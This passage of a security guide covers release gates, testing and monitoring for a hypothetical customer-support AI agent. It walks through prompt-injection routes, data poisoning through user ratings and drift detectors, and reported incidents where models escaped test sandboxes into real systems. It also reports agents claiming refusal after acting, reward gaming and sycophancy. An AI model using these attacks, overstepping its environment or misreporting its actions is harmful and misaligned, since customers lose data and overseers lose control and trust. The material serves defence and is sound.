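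The returns classifier is the one a software inventory would probably miss. It contains no code or weights from support model 7, and would keep working if somebody deleted that model. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate, which would not cover this link. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's definition also includes things that are largely derived from one another. In its guidelines, the group asks for a model's ancestry, including models used for distillation, and for the methods used to create synthetic data. A company that uses one model's output to train another should record that link, even when the two models have nothing else in common.

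Hashes alone are not enough for the search either. Converting a model to another format or storing its weights at lower precision changes the hash, but a backdoor may well survive. The ancestry field connects the converted copy to the original, but only if whoever converted the model filled it in.

Some of the items the search finds may be harmless. For software, a supplier can publish a notice in a format called VEX, stating whether a vulnerability affects a product. For example, the vulnerability might not affect a product that never runs the faulty function. Such a notice is much harder to write for a model. The returns classifier may have learned nothing from the poisoned tickets, but the company cannot show this by pointing to a line of code that never runs. If the company knows the attacker's trigger, it can test the classifier with it. Otherwise, it should treat the classifier as affected.

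### Withdrawing and repairing a model

Patching software can be slow too. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the Java logging package Log4j, affected millions of applications and devices. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the package could be as many as twelve layers deep in a program's dependencies, and some projects had to wait for the layers in between to update. But each update was a small code change, and developers could usually build and test a new version quickly.

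A patched library could be in all three products within hours, but repairing a model takes longer because each repair means more training. Suppose the company needs two days to train each affected model and one to test it. It first spends three days retraining and testing support model 7 without the September tickets, because it needs the new model to relabel the returns and teach the call summariser. Even if it then repairs the other two models at the same time, the work takes at least six days.

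Going back to an older version is faster, if the company kept one. The inventory shows that support model 6 is clean, so the company could switch to it the same day. But the software around it may have changed since. If version 7 introduced a new way to request an order, version 6 may write requests that the current code rejects. The company should keep the matching prompts and tool settings with each model, and occasionally test that it can restore the whole set.

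Withdrawing a model that other people have downloaded is harder still. The publisher can delete it from Hugging Face, but can't delete the copies on users' machines. The signatures on those copies remain valid because the files haven't changed. Other people may also have fine-tuned the model and published the results under new names, with new hashes and signatures.

Publishers therefore need a separate list of withdrawn models, and users' servers have to check it when they load a model and while the model is running. If somebody else made the model, the server should also check the list for the models it was derived from. The publisher needs to sign the list too, because otherwise an attacker could shut down a company's support service by adding the sound model it uses to the list.

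## Security checks in a shared pipeline

A security gate stops a release when an inventory or a scan gives a bad result. Without that step, inventories and scans protect nobody. Each gate needs an input, a check, a rule for blocking and a named person who can override the rule. One sequence of gates can cover code, data and models.

### Eight gates in order

The appliance company could use this sequence for its support agent. The limits are examples, and each company would have to set its own.

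| Gate | Input | Check | Blocks if | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | A change to code, prompts, settings or the mix of training data | Secret scan, static analysis, a colleague's review | A scan finds a secret or serious flaw, or nobody has reviewed the change | Security lead, but never for a working secret |
| Dependency intake | Packages, tools and downloaded models | Version, hash, known vulnerabilities, model-file scan | The hash differs, the release is under a day old, or a model file could run unapproved code | Security engineer, for urgent fixes |
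| Data intake | New tickets and customers' ratings | Format, source, number per customer, comparison with earlier months | One customer supplies more than 20 tickets, or the share of refund claims jumps | Data owner and security engineer together |
| Training | Code, data and a starting model | Hashes of everything the job loads | Any hash is missing from the approved list | Nobody |
| Evaluation | The trained model | Accuracy, simulated attacks, comparison with a reference model | The agent reveals a stranger's record, or accuracy is over 3 points below the reference | Product owner and security lead together |
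| Packaging | Model, chat template, agent code and prompts | Dynamic tests of the whole agent, inventory, signing | A test fails, or the inventory omits a file | Security lead, for minor gaps in the inventory |
| Release | The signed package | Signature, signer and version, then a trial with 1% of customers | The signature check fails, or complaints exceed a limit | Product owner for the trial, nobody for the signature |
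| Retraining | New data or a drift alarm | Cause of the alarm, then every gate from data intake onwards | Nobody can explain the change in the data | Product owner and security lead together |

To save money, the company should compare hashes to find any wrong file before it starts training a model. The comparison takes seconds or minutes, while training takes two days. Nobody can override the training gate, because it is better for an engineer who needs another dataset to send it through data intake.

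Different changes need different gates. A new delivery-address page in the company's shop needs only the software checks. A reworded prompt for the agent needs evaluation but no training. Ordinary code that gives the agent a new tool also needs evaluation, because the model might call a refund function for the wrong customer even if a static scanner finds nothing wrong with the code.

Packaging can invalidate the evaluation results. Engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision at this stage to make it cheaper to run, so customers receive a slightly different model from the one that passed. The company should repeat the behavioural tests on the finished package, using the same type of chip that will run the model for customers.

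The OpenSSF white paper by Evans, Shorov and their colleagues also recommends giving each data source a trust level and not mixing trusted and less trusted data in cleaning jobs. Under its rules, test data should be more recent than training data, so a model trained on tickets up to September should be tested on tickets from October. The person responsible for testing a pipeline's security should sign the pipeline before deployment. *Towards Secure MLOps* also describes an approval step before release that combines automated evaluation with manual review.

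### Why some gates give a statistical answer

A file's hash either matches the approved one or it doesn't, and repeating the check gives the same answer. Scanners also give a yes or no, though the answer can be wrong. The evaluation gate is harder to get right because it depends on predicting how the agent will respond to messages nobody has written yet. Testers can try only a sample of messages, so the result is an estimate.

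Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a stranger's record from the agent, and none succeeds. If the agent's true leak rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and for higher rates it is smaller. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. With *n* tests and no leaks, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

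A limit of 1% may not be good enough. If attackers made 10,000 similar attempts, up to about 100 might succeed. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts, with none succeeding, to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the messages the agent will receive. Thirty prompts run ten times each give much less information than 300 different prompts. Attackers who study the agent may write messages quite unlike the testers' prompts, and the 1% limit doesn't apply to those messages or to an untested trigger such as "copper kettle Tuesday".

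Blocking a model after any failure makes sense when the failure reveals a customer's record, since engineers should investigate every such case anyway. For lesser failures, such as slightly wrong refund advice, the rule would reject many acceptable models. Suppose the company would accept a failure rate of 0.5% but not 1%. It could run 3,000 tests and allow up to 20 failures:

| True failure rate (%) | Chance of passing with 0 failures allowed in 300 tests (%) | Chance of passing with 20 failures allowed in 3,000 tests (%) |
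|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74 | Over 99 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 92 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Under 0.1 |

Both rules stop nearly all the bad models, but the larger test passes far more of the good ones. The company has to choose the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise a team with a deadline may decide that 23 failures are close enough.

For safety-critical uses, Evans and Shorov suggest having the deployment system accept only models whose attested score is above the threshold.

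### OpenSSF's tools and the gaps between them

The white paper lists free tools for all nine stages of its lifecycle. This is a selection:

| Stage | Tools | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Threat Dragon | Diagrams of the system and its threats |
| Data engineering | Great Expectations, Deequ | Tests of data against set rules |
| Experimentation | MLflow, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Records of experiments, simulated attacks on models |
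| Pipeline development and testing | Giskard, AFL++ | Tests of model behaviour, malformed inputs |
| Continuous integration | Dependency-Track, ModelScan | Searches for vulnerable packages and dangerous model files |
| Continuous deployment | Sigstore, Argo CD | Signatures, and a check that deployed settings match the approved ones |
| Continuous training | Evidently, whylogs | Comparison of new data with old |
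| Model serving | Garak, LLM Guard | Simulated attacks, and filters on input and output |
| Monitoring | Evidently, whylogs | Alerts about drift and unusual data |

Evans and Shorov do not claim that these tools are the best and give no detection rates, but they do describe what the tools miss. They write that static code scanners "do not understand ML context". A scanner might flag a dangerous file permission in a training program, but it won't detect that the program fails to normalise its inputs or that an evaluation script is inadequate. A typical set of scanning rules might even miss an unsafe way of saving a model.

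An inadequate evaluation script can disable the most important behavioural gate. Suppose the company's script skips conversations that end in an error, and the agent's worst answers tend to cause errors. The agent's scores would be too high even though the code was tidy and secure. The company should treat evaluation code as security code and have a specialist review it. It can also occasionally submit a deliberately faulty model to confirm that the gate blocks it.

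The tools also have gaps in coverage. The dependency scanners check libraries but not model weights, the origin of training data or a model's resistance to attack. OWASP's SAMM, a framework for measuring the maturity of a company's security work, does not cover the risks of retraining. Tools that try to explain a model's decisions have limited ability to reveal hidden backdoors. The white paper also criticizes CycloneDX for leaving out key parts of machine-learning pipelines, but this criticism is weaker because the format has supported descriptions of models and datasets since 2023.

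### Continuous training

With continuous training, new data can change the product several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions, such as whether they keep an edit. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing for regressions. For its Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

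Nobody can carefully review five models a day by hand, and automated tests miss some changes. Composer learned to avoid writing risky code by asking users clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. No attacker was involved, but one could try to exploit the same dependence on users' reactions.

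Slow poisoning is especially hard to catch if a company compares each version of a model only with the one before. Suppose a company retrains its agent monthly and allows accuracy to fall by up to 1 percentage point from the previous month, to allow for random variation. An attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.8 points a month would pass every check, and after ten months accuracy would be 8 points lower. If the company compared every version with the same reference model and set a limit of 3 points, it would block the fourth poisoned version.

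Evans and Shorov recommend a signed reference model from the experimentation stage. Given the same inputs, the automated pipeline should produce a model that behaves similarly. Comparing the two helps locate a problem. If the company retrains on the old tickets and gets a model that behaves differently from the reference, something in the pipeline has probably changed. If the old tickets still give the expected model and the new ones don't, the cause is probably in the new data.

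The reference also becomes outdated. When the company changes its refund rules, a correct new model will give different answers from the old one. The company should then update the affected test questions and approve a new reference itself, because if the pipeline replaced the reference automatically, an attacker could shift it along with the model. Tests of behavior that should never change, such as refusing to reveal strangers' records, can stay the same for years.

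A reference model can also help screen data before training. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector that compares new data with a reference model's predictions and adds up the deviations, so that many small ones can raise an alarm. But attackers could make poisoned data harder to detect by making it deviate less. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, predicts that future attackers will spread poison over many training rounds for this reason.

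Frequent releases also weaken a statistical gate. A version with a 1% failure rate has only a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the pipeline produced such a version every week and tested each with new prompts, there would be a 93% chance that at least one passed within a year. A company that retrains more often therefore needs stricter tests for each version.

### Votes and drift alarms as ways in

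Customers can teach a model falsehoods through their ratings, even though they can't write the answers they rate. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack in which an ordinary user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the answer when it is false. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them from the attack. In multiple-choice questions about imaginary animals, the model went from choosing false statements 5% of the time to as much as 65%, while its score on a general benchmark stayed at about 60%.

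Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the success rate from 34% to 73%. The effect was much weaker in open-ended answers, only 16% of which contained the false claims even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure code was easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after 200 poisoned examples. The company could limit how many votes each customer contributes and discard votes on answers that the customer's own message dictated.

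Drift detectors can give attackers another way to tamper with a model, because some teams retrain on the new data the detector flags as most unusual. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied a malware classifier retrained this way. The attacker submitted harmless, correctly labelled files containing a hidden trigger. On one dataset, adding 100 of these files to the training set made the classifier label 87–100% of malware with the same trigger as harmless, depending on the trigger's design.

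To succeed fully, the malware also had to stay out of the 500 most unusual files, which analysts would inspect. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made this harder, because the retrained detector ranked files with the trigger as unusual. A second model with a different design can therefore be a useful check. The experiments assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, so they don't show how easily a real attacker could get that many files selected for retraining.

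The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) warns that staff may mistake the damage from an attack for natural drift. Teams usually respond to drift by retraining on recent data, which could add more of the attacker's examples. The retraining gate should therefore require an explanation for the drift first.

### Rolling back

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Because a rollback can take this long, a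 company should also prepare a faster temporary measure. For example, the appliance company could turn off the agent's refund tool within minutes while it restores an older model.

Evans and Shorov recommend being able to roll back to an earlier model, but this can conflict with their advice to use version control to stop anyone from installing an old, vulnerable one. The company can do both by keeping a short, signed list of versions that are still safe to restore. When somebody finds a flaw in a listed version, the security lead removes it.

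After slow poisoning, the previous version may be almost as bad as the current one. The company should go back to a version from before the suspicious data began, even if later versions passed every gate. It also has to pause automatic retraining and remove the bad data, or the next cycle will bring the problem back. The same goes for conversations with the faulty model, which the company has to remove because the agent saves them in the ticket archive and they may contain the model's mistakes.

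### How much people can review

Several of the eight gates rely on human reviewers, and AI coding tools have greatly increased the amount they have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

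| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| An automated review | 19 | 84 |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares mean that the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

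Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures would miss an undiscovered security flaw. The researchers studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and they acknowledge that their measures don't cover incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

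Wider data shows a less uniform change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed the most automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

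An approval gate can't verify that the reviewer read the change. The company should therefore reserve careful human review for the changes that could do the most harm, such as changes to the agent's database access, the release workflow, the data mix and the evaluation code. Low-risk changes, such as a spelling correction on a help page, could go through with automated checks alone. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes need human review and tracking which code people no longer review.

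### Delay and false alarms

People are more likely to avoid security checks that are slow. *AI for DevSecOps* (Fu, Pasuksmit and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) notes that manual security review takes a lot of effort and can delay delivery. Behavioural tests can be slow too, but engineers can run them in parallel. Running 3,000 test conversations of ten seconds each takes more than eight hours with one copy of the agent, but 25 minutes with 20 copies.

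False alarms take up staff time even when each scanner is fairly accurate. Suppose a company makes 50 harmless changes a day, and each goes through six checks, each of which wrongly raises an alarm 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the checks will block about 11% of the changes and raise six false alarms a day. At 20 minutes per alarm, staff will spend two hours a day reviewing them. If AI tools double the number of changes, that rises to four hours.

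A new scanner should give warnings without blocking the pipeline until the team knows its false-alarm rate. The company can then block the pipeline only for the kinds of findings that are usually right and serious, and combine alerts about the same flaw. Evans and Shorov similarly suggest starting with a few crucial tools that are easy to integrate and adding more sophisticated ones later.

### Overrides

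Some overrides are necessary, such as skipping the one-day wait for an urgent security fix. The person who overrides a gate should not be the author of the change, and should record the reason and an expiry date. When staff regularly override the same rule, the company should fix it.

Passing every test should not guarantee release either. Before OpenAI released its flattering update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers approved the release based on the favourable numbers, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a score.

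It should be easier to stop a release than to force one through. Any engineer on duty could be allowed to pause a release or restore an approved version, while releasing a model that failed evaluation would need approval from two senior people. These permissions have to match across tools. The Cloud Security Alliance describes users who have few rights in the data versioning system but can use their broad rights in the CI/CD system to influence which model the company deploys. Changes to a gate's settings need the same approval as an override, because an engineer who can edit the settings can also override the gate.

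## Testing and monitoring the deployed system

The pipeline's gates check the support agent before each release. Once it is live, customers and attackers use the model together with its tools and permissions, the documents it retrieves and the website around it. The combination of these parts can create a flaw even when each part works correctly on its own.

### How every part can pass and the system fail

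A model test sends prompts to the model alone and examines the answers. A component test covers one piece of ordinary software, such as the database's login check. In a whole-system test, testers start with the access an attacker would have, such as a customer's, and try to cause a particular harm by any route.

Suppose the support agent also reads product reviews, so that it can tell customers whether a kettle is noisy. An attacker posts a review containing a hidden instruction for the agent to end its answer with a picture from the attacker's website and to put the customer's home address in the picture's URL. When a customer asks about a kettle they have ordered, the agent reads the order and the review and follows the instruction. The chat page then loads the picture, and the customer's browser sends the home address to the attacker.

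| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model refuse to reveal strangers' records? | Pass, because the record belongs to the customer in the chat |
| Database | Does it return only the logged-in customer's records? | Pass, for the same reason |
| Chat page | Does it show pictures and block harmful scripts? | Pass, because a picture is not a script |
| Whole system | Can an outsider obtain a customer's address? | Fail |

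The company can fix this without changing the model. If the chat page loads pictures only from the company's own site and removes links to other sites, the address cannot leak through the page, even when the model follows the instruction.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. In one, the testers used prompt injections to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They used another injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, then ran the script and took private user data. In a different operation, the server had an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a specially made video could cause it to send requests to internal systems. No test of the model would have found this flaw.

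The team advises starting with the harm an attacker could do, then working backwards to the possible routes. It also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. For example, one image-reading model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same words appeared in a picture. The lessons come from experience and include no success rates, so they are more useful for planning a test than for estimating risk.

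### A whole-system test, step by step

For the support agent, a test could go like this:

1. Choose a goal. The testers take one from the threat model, such as "an outsider obtains a customer's address".
2. Set limits. A manager gives written permission that lists the systems, accounts, dates and actions the testers may use, and names someone who can stop the test.
3. Build a copy. It has the same model, chips, instructions, tools and permissions as the live agent, but invented customers.
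4. Attack it. A penetration tester looks for ordinary flaws, while a colleague tries prompt injections. They share what they find, because either may supply a step the other needs.
5. Record the path. The testers save every message, tool call and database query, along with the version of each part, so that engineers can replay the attack.
6. Fix it. Engineers look first for a step that several attack paths share.
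7. Retest. The testers replay the old attack, then design new ones with full knowledge of the fix.

In the review attack, the penetration tester might notice that the review form accepts text that readers cannot see. This looks like a minor fault on its own, but the colleague can use it to hide an instruction, which gives them a way to reach customers' addresses.

The testers also need a reliable way to tell whether an attack worked, because a chatbot may print passwords it has made up, as may have happened in the 2026 STRIDE-AI test. If each fictitious customer in the test data has a distinctive address, the testers can recognise a real leak when that address appears where it should not.

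Testers who read only an agent's replies can also mistake a successful attack for a failed one. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and the customer database Salesforce. Their judging programs check the state of the copy after each attack, for example whether money has moved. Agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, two toolkits for making agents, often carried out a harmful action and then replied that they refused to do it.

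One of the platform's attacks uses two ordinary tools, email and a Salesforce database. The attacker plants a forged email thread in which the user seems to have approved sharing some confidential data. The agent reads the thread, retrieves the data from Salesforce and emails it to the attacker. Both tools work as designed, and the attack succeeds because the agent treats an email as proof of consent.

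Across the platform's tasks, hidden instructions from third parties succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's ADK and about 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant agent tested. The researchers had developed these attacks against a stand-in agent and kept effective ones, so the rates come from a deliberately hard test and don't measure how often everyday messages would do harm.

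### Why a retest needs new attacks

A fix can stop every attack the testers have tried and still be weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original studies had reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

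One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then used a program that generated many messages and varied the most promising ones, which raised the success rate above 95%. One successful message presented the malicious task as a required step before the user's request. Repeating the request did not stop this attack, because the model treated the malicious step as part of fulfilling the request.

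Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. A customer who can send the support agent only a few messages an hour would find its defences harder to break. But an attacker may be able to practise elsewhere, especially on an agent built from a model that anyone can download.

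The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, saw the same effect with a model from October 2024. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks were not just fitted to the test. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

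Retesting is also necessary when a supplier changes a tool. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) studied tools that become harmful in a later update. The attack worked consistently in all seven agent frameworks, while the agents still completed most of their ordinary tasks. Testing their performance on those tasks would therefore have revealed little sign of the attack.

### What retries do to a low success rate

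An attack that works 1% of the time sounds rare, but as the earlier example of a 99% filter showed, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The table extends the calculation to other rates:

| Success per attempt (%) | In 10 attempts (%) | In 100 attempts (%) | In 1,000 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 39 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 63 | Over 99.9 |
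| 8.5 | 59 | Over 99.9 | Over 99.9 |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To count as a success, most attacks had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

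For every model, successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts. The per-attempt success rate also doesn't show how many scenarios a model is vulnerable in. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

Unlike a stranger writing to the support agent, these attackers could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to mislead the agent, while a real customer can keep talking. The agents mostly used simulated tools, so the results give little evidence of how much a control outside the model, such as the company's database check, would have helped.

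The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often wrong. In CAISI's tests, repeating five attacks 25 times each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one success in 25 would have been almost certain. Some tasks were probably easy to hijack and others very hard. For example, the average would be 80% if four of the five attacks always succeeded within 25 attempts and the fifth never did.

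Testers should report results for each harmful action separately, with the number of attempts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends averaging over several sessions because a rate from one session may not be reproducible. Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but an attacker who wants one customer's address needs to succeed only once, so the company also has to estimate how many attempts someone could make.

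### AI agents as testers

People cannot try thousands of attacks before every release, so companies increasingly give this work to AI agents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. During training, it attacked a group of models that were learning to resist. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack that succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their own task. The researchers used many defenders because training against only one had often produced an attacker that relied on a few tricks.

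The researchers then gave GPT-Red scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, which were not part of its training. It succeeded in more of them than the human competitors had. Its average success rate was below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 did much better than earlier models, though OpenAI was testing its own model with its own attacker. Some of the strongest attacks that the researchers had kept out of training still often worked.

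GPT-Red also attacked a deployed system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the business, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three. The attack on the live machine included false details that made a message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Ordinary software could have blocked this by checking the sender's account before accepting a price change.

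The task given to an AI tester limits what it can find. In most of GPT-Red's training, the researchers chose the attack's goal and entry point. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. For the support agent, the most valuable discovery might be that product reviews reach the model at all, but a tester given the review field as a starting point cannot make that discovery.

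AI testers can also become repetitive. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacks in three runs of an adaptive attacker had lost 37–39% of their variety by the twelfth round, measured by how much they differed in meaning, but their success rate was higher than at the start. Changes in the attacks' length accounted for part of the loss, and the experiment had no comparison group that could establish the cause. Still, a company that looked only at the success rate would have thought its testing was improving. *AutoPI* (2026) presents a tester designed to find substantially different attacks instead of rewording the same one.

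In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI systems carry out ordinary penetration testing on the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, with nine valid findings from 11 reports. It could investigate several machines at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

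The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The often-quoted $18 an hour is for another version, which came seventh and had only 55% of its reports confirmed.

Both versions had trouble with graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS reached the same page, reported some minor faults and moved on. It also reported successful logins that had actually failed, because it misread the server's reply. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers would not open its web page. Newer models have probably reduced some of these weaknesses. The AI and the professionals missed different things, which is a good reason to use both, with a person confirming what the AI reports.

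### Keeping a test away from real systems

An AI tester can do damage if it can reach systems outside its test environment. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and reached systems at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

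In each case Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The details differed:

- In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
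- In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour, but by September it had changed its view. It found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly kept pursuing the task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A company can close the connection before deciding how much the model was to blame.

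Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment. Testers check this before every evaluation. They also have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This search is useful because OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which a check of the settings would not have revealed.

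Testers should confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent that cannot reach its target may look for another. They should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts. The instruction still applies if wrong network settings make the statement "There is no internet access" false. A monitor should also stop the run if the model exceeds its limits.

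The appliance company's test copy should hold no live credentials and have no network access to the live shop. Simulated email and payment services can replace the real ones. The invented companies should use domain names reserved for testing, so that none belongs to a real business.

A copy can still differ from the live system, perhaps because someone gave the live agent an extra permission, so the company may also want to run a small live test with its own test accounts. During the university study, a researcher watched every AI session while IT staff watched the network. They could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. None of the agents went outside the permitted area.

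### Joining software and model signals

Testing cannot cover every message that customers will send, so the company also has to watch the live agent. If nobody examines the logs, they help only after the damage is done. Of the 13 articles that Calefato and colleagues reviewed, nine recommended monitoring models and pipelines with metrics and logs, but only four recommended systems that detect anomalies and raise alerts.

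The website, the agent and the database usually keep separate logs. If each entry carries the same conversation number, the company can join them:

| Signal | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Logins and new accounts | A stolen account, or one person using many |
| Messages, and which tickets and reviews the agent read | The text that carried an instruction |
| Versions of the model, chat template and tool settings | A change that nobody approved |
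| Tool calls, with the logged-in customer's number | A request for a stranger's record |
| Records that the database returned | Whether the request succeeded |
| Connections to outside addresses | Data leaving the company |
| Refusals, answer length and computing cost | Repeated probing, or an attempt to use up capacity |
| Refunds and complaints | Harm that the other signals missed |

A new account, a long review and an image request to an unfamiliar website might each seem harmless to the team that sees it. A log that joins these events in order shows the path of the review attack. That log contains a lot of personal data, so the company should limit who can read it, delete old entries and keep passwords and tokens out of it.

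Alarms should depend more on what the agent does than what it says. Most of the winning attacks in the Gray Swan competition left no trace in the final answer. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the 2026 incidents, one type that reads reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. For the support agent, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the customer number in each query with the logged-in customer's number and raise an alarm if they differ, regardless of what any message says.

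Monitoring also limits what an attacker can gain by retrying. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the company notices 5% of failed attempts and blocks the account. Each attempt then has a 4.95% chance of ending in a block, so an attacker who keeps trying has a 1 ÷ (1 + 4.95), or about 17%, chance of succeeding before the block. With five accounts, the chance rises to 60%, so the company should also make new accounts slow to create and look for links between them. If the company noticed half of the failed attempts, the chance would be about 2% with one account and 10% with five.

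### Telling drift from attack

Natural drift and an attack can produce the same first signal. Suppose refund requests rise from 4% to 6% of the agent's conversations in a week. The company may have sold a faulty batch of kettles, or someone may be testing ways to trick the agent. The joined log helps to separate the two explanations:

| Question | Points towards drift | Points towards attack |
|---|---|---|
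| Who is responsible for the rise? | Many long-standing customers | A few accounts, or many new ones |
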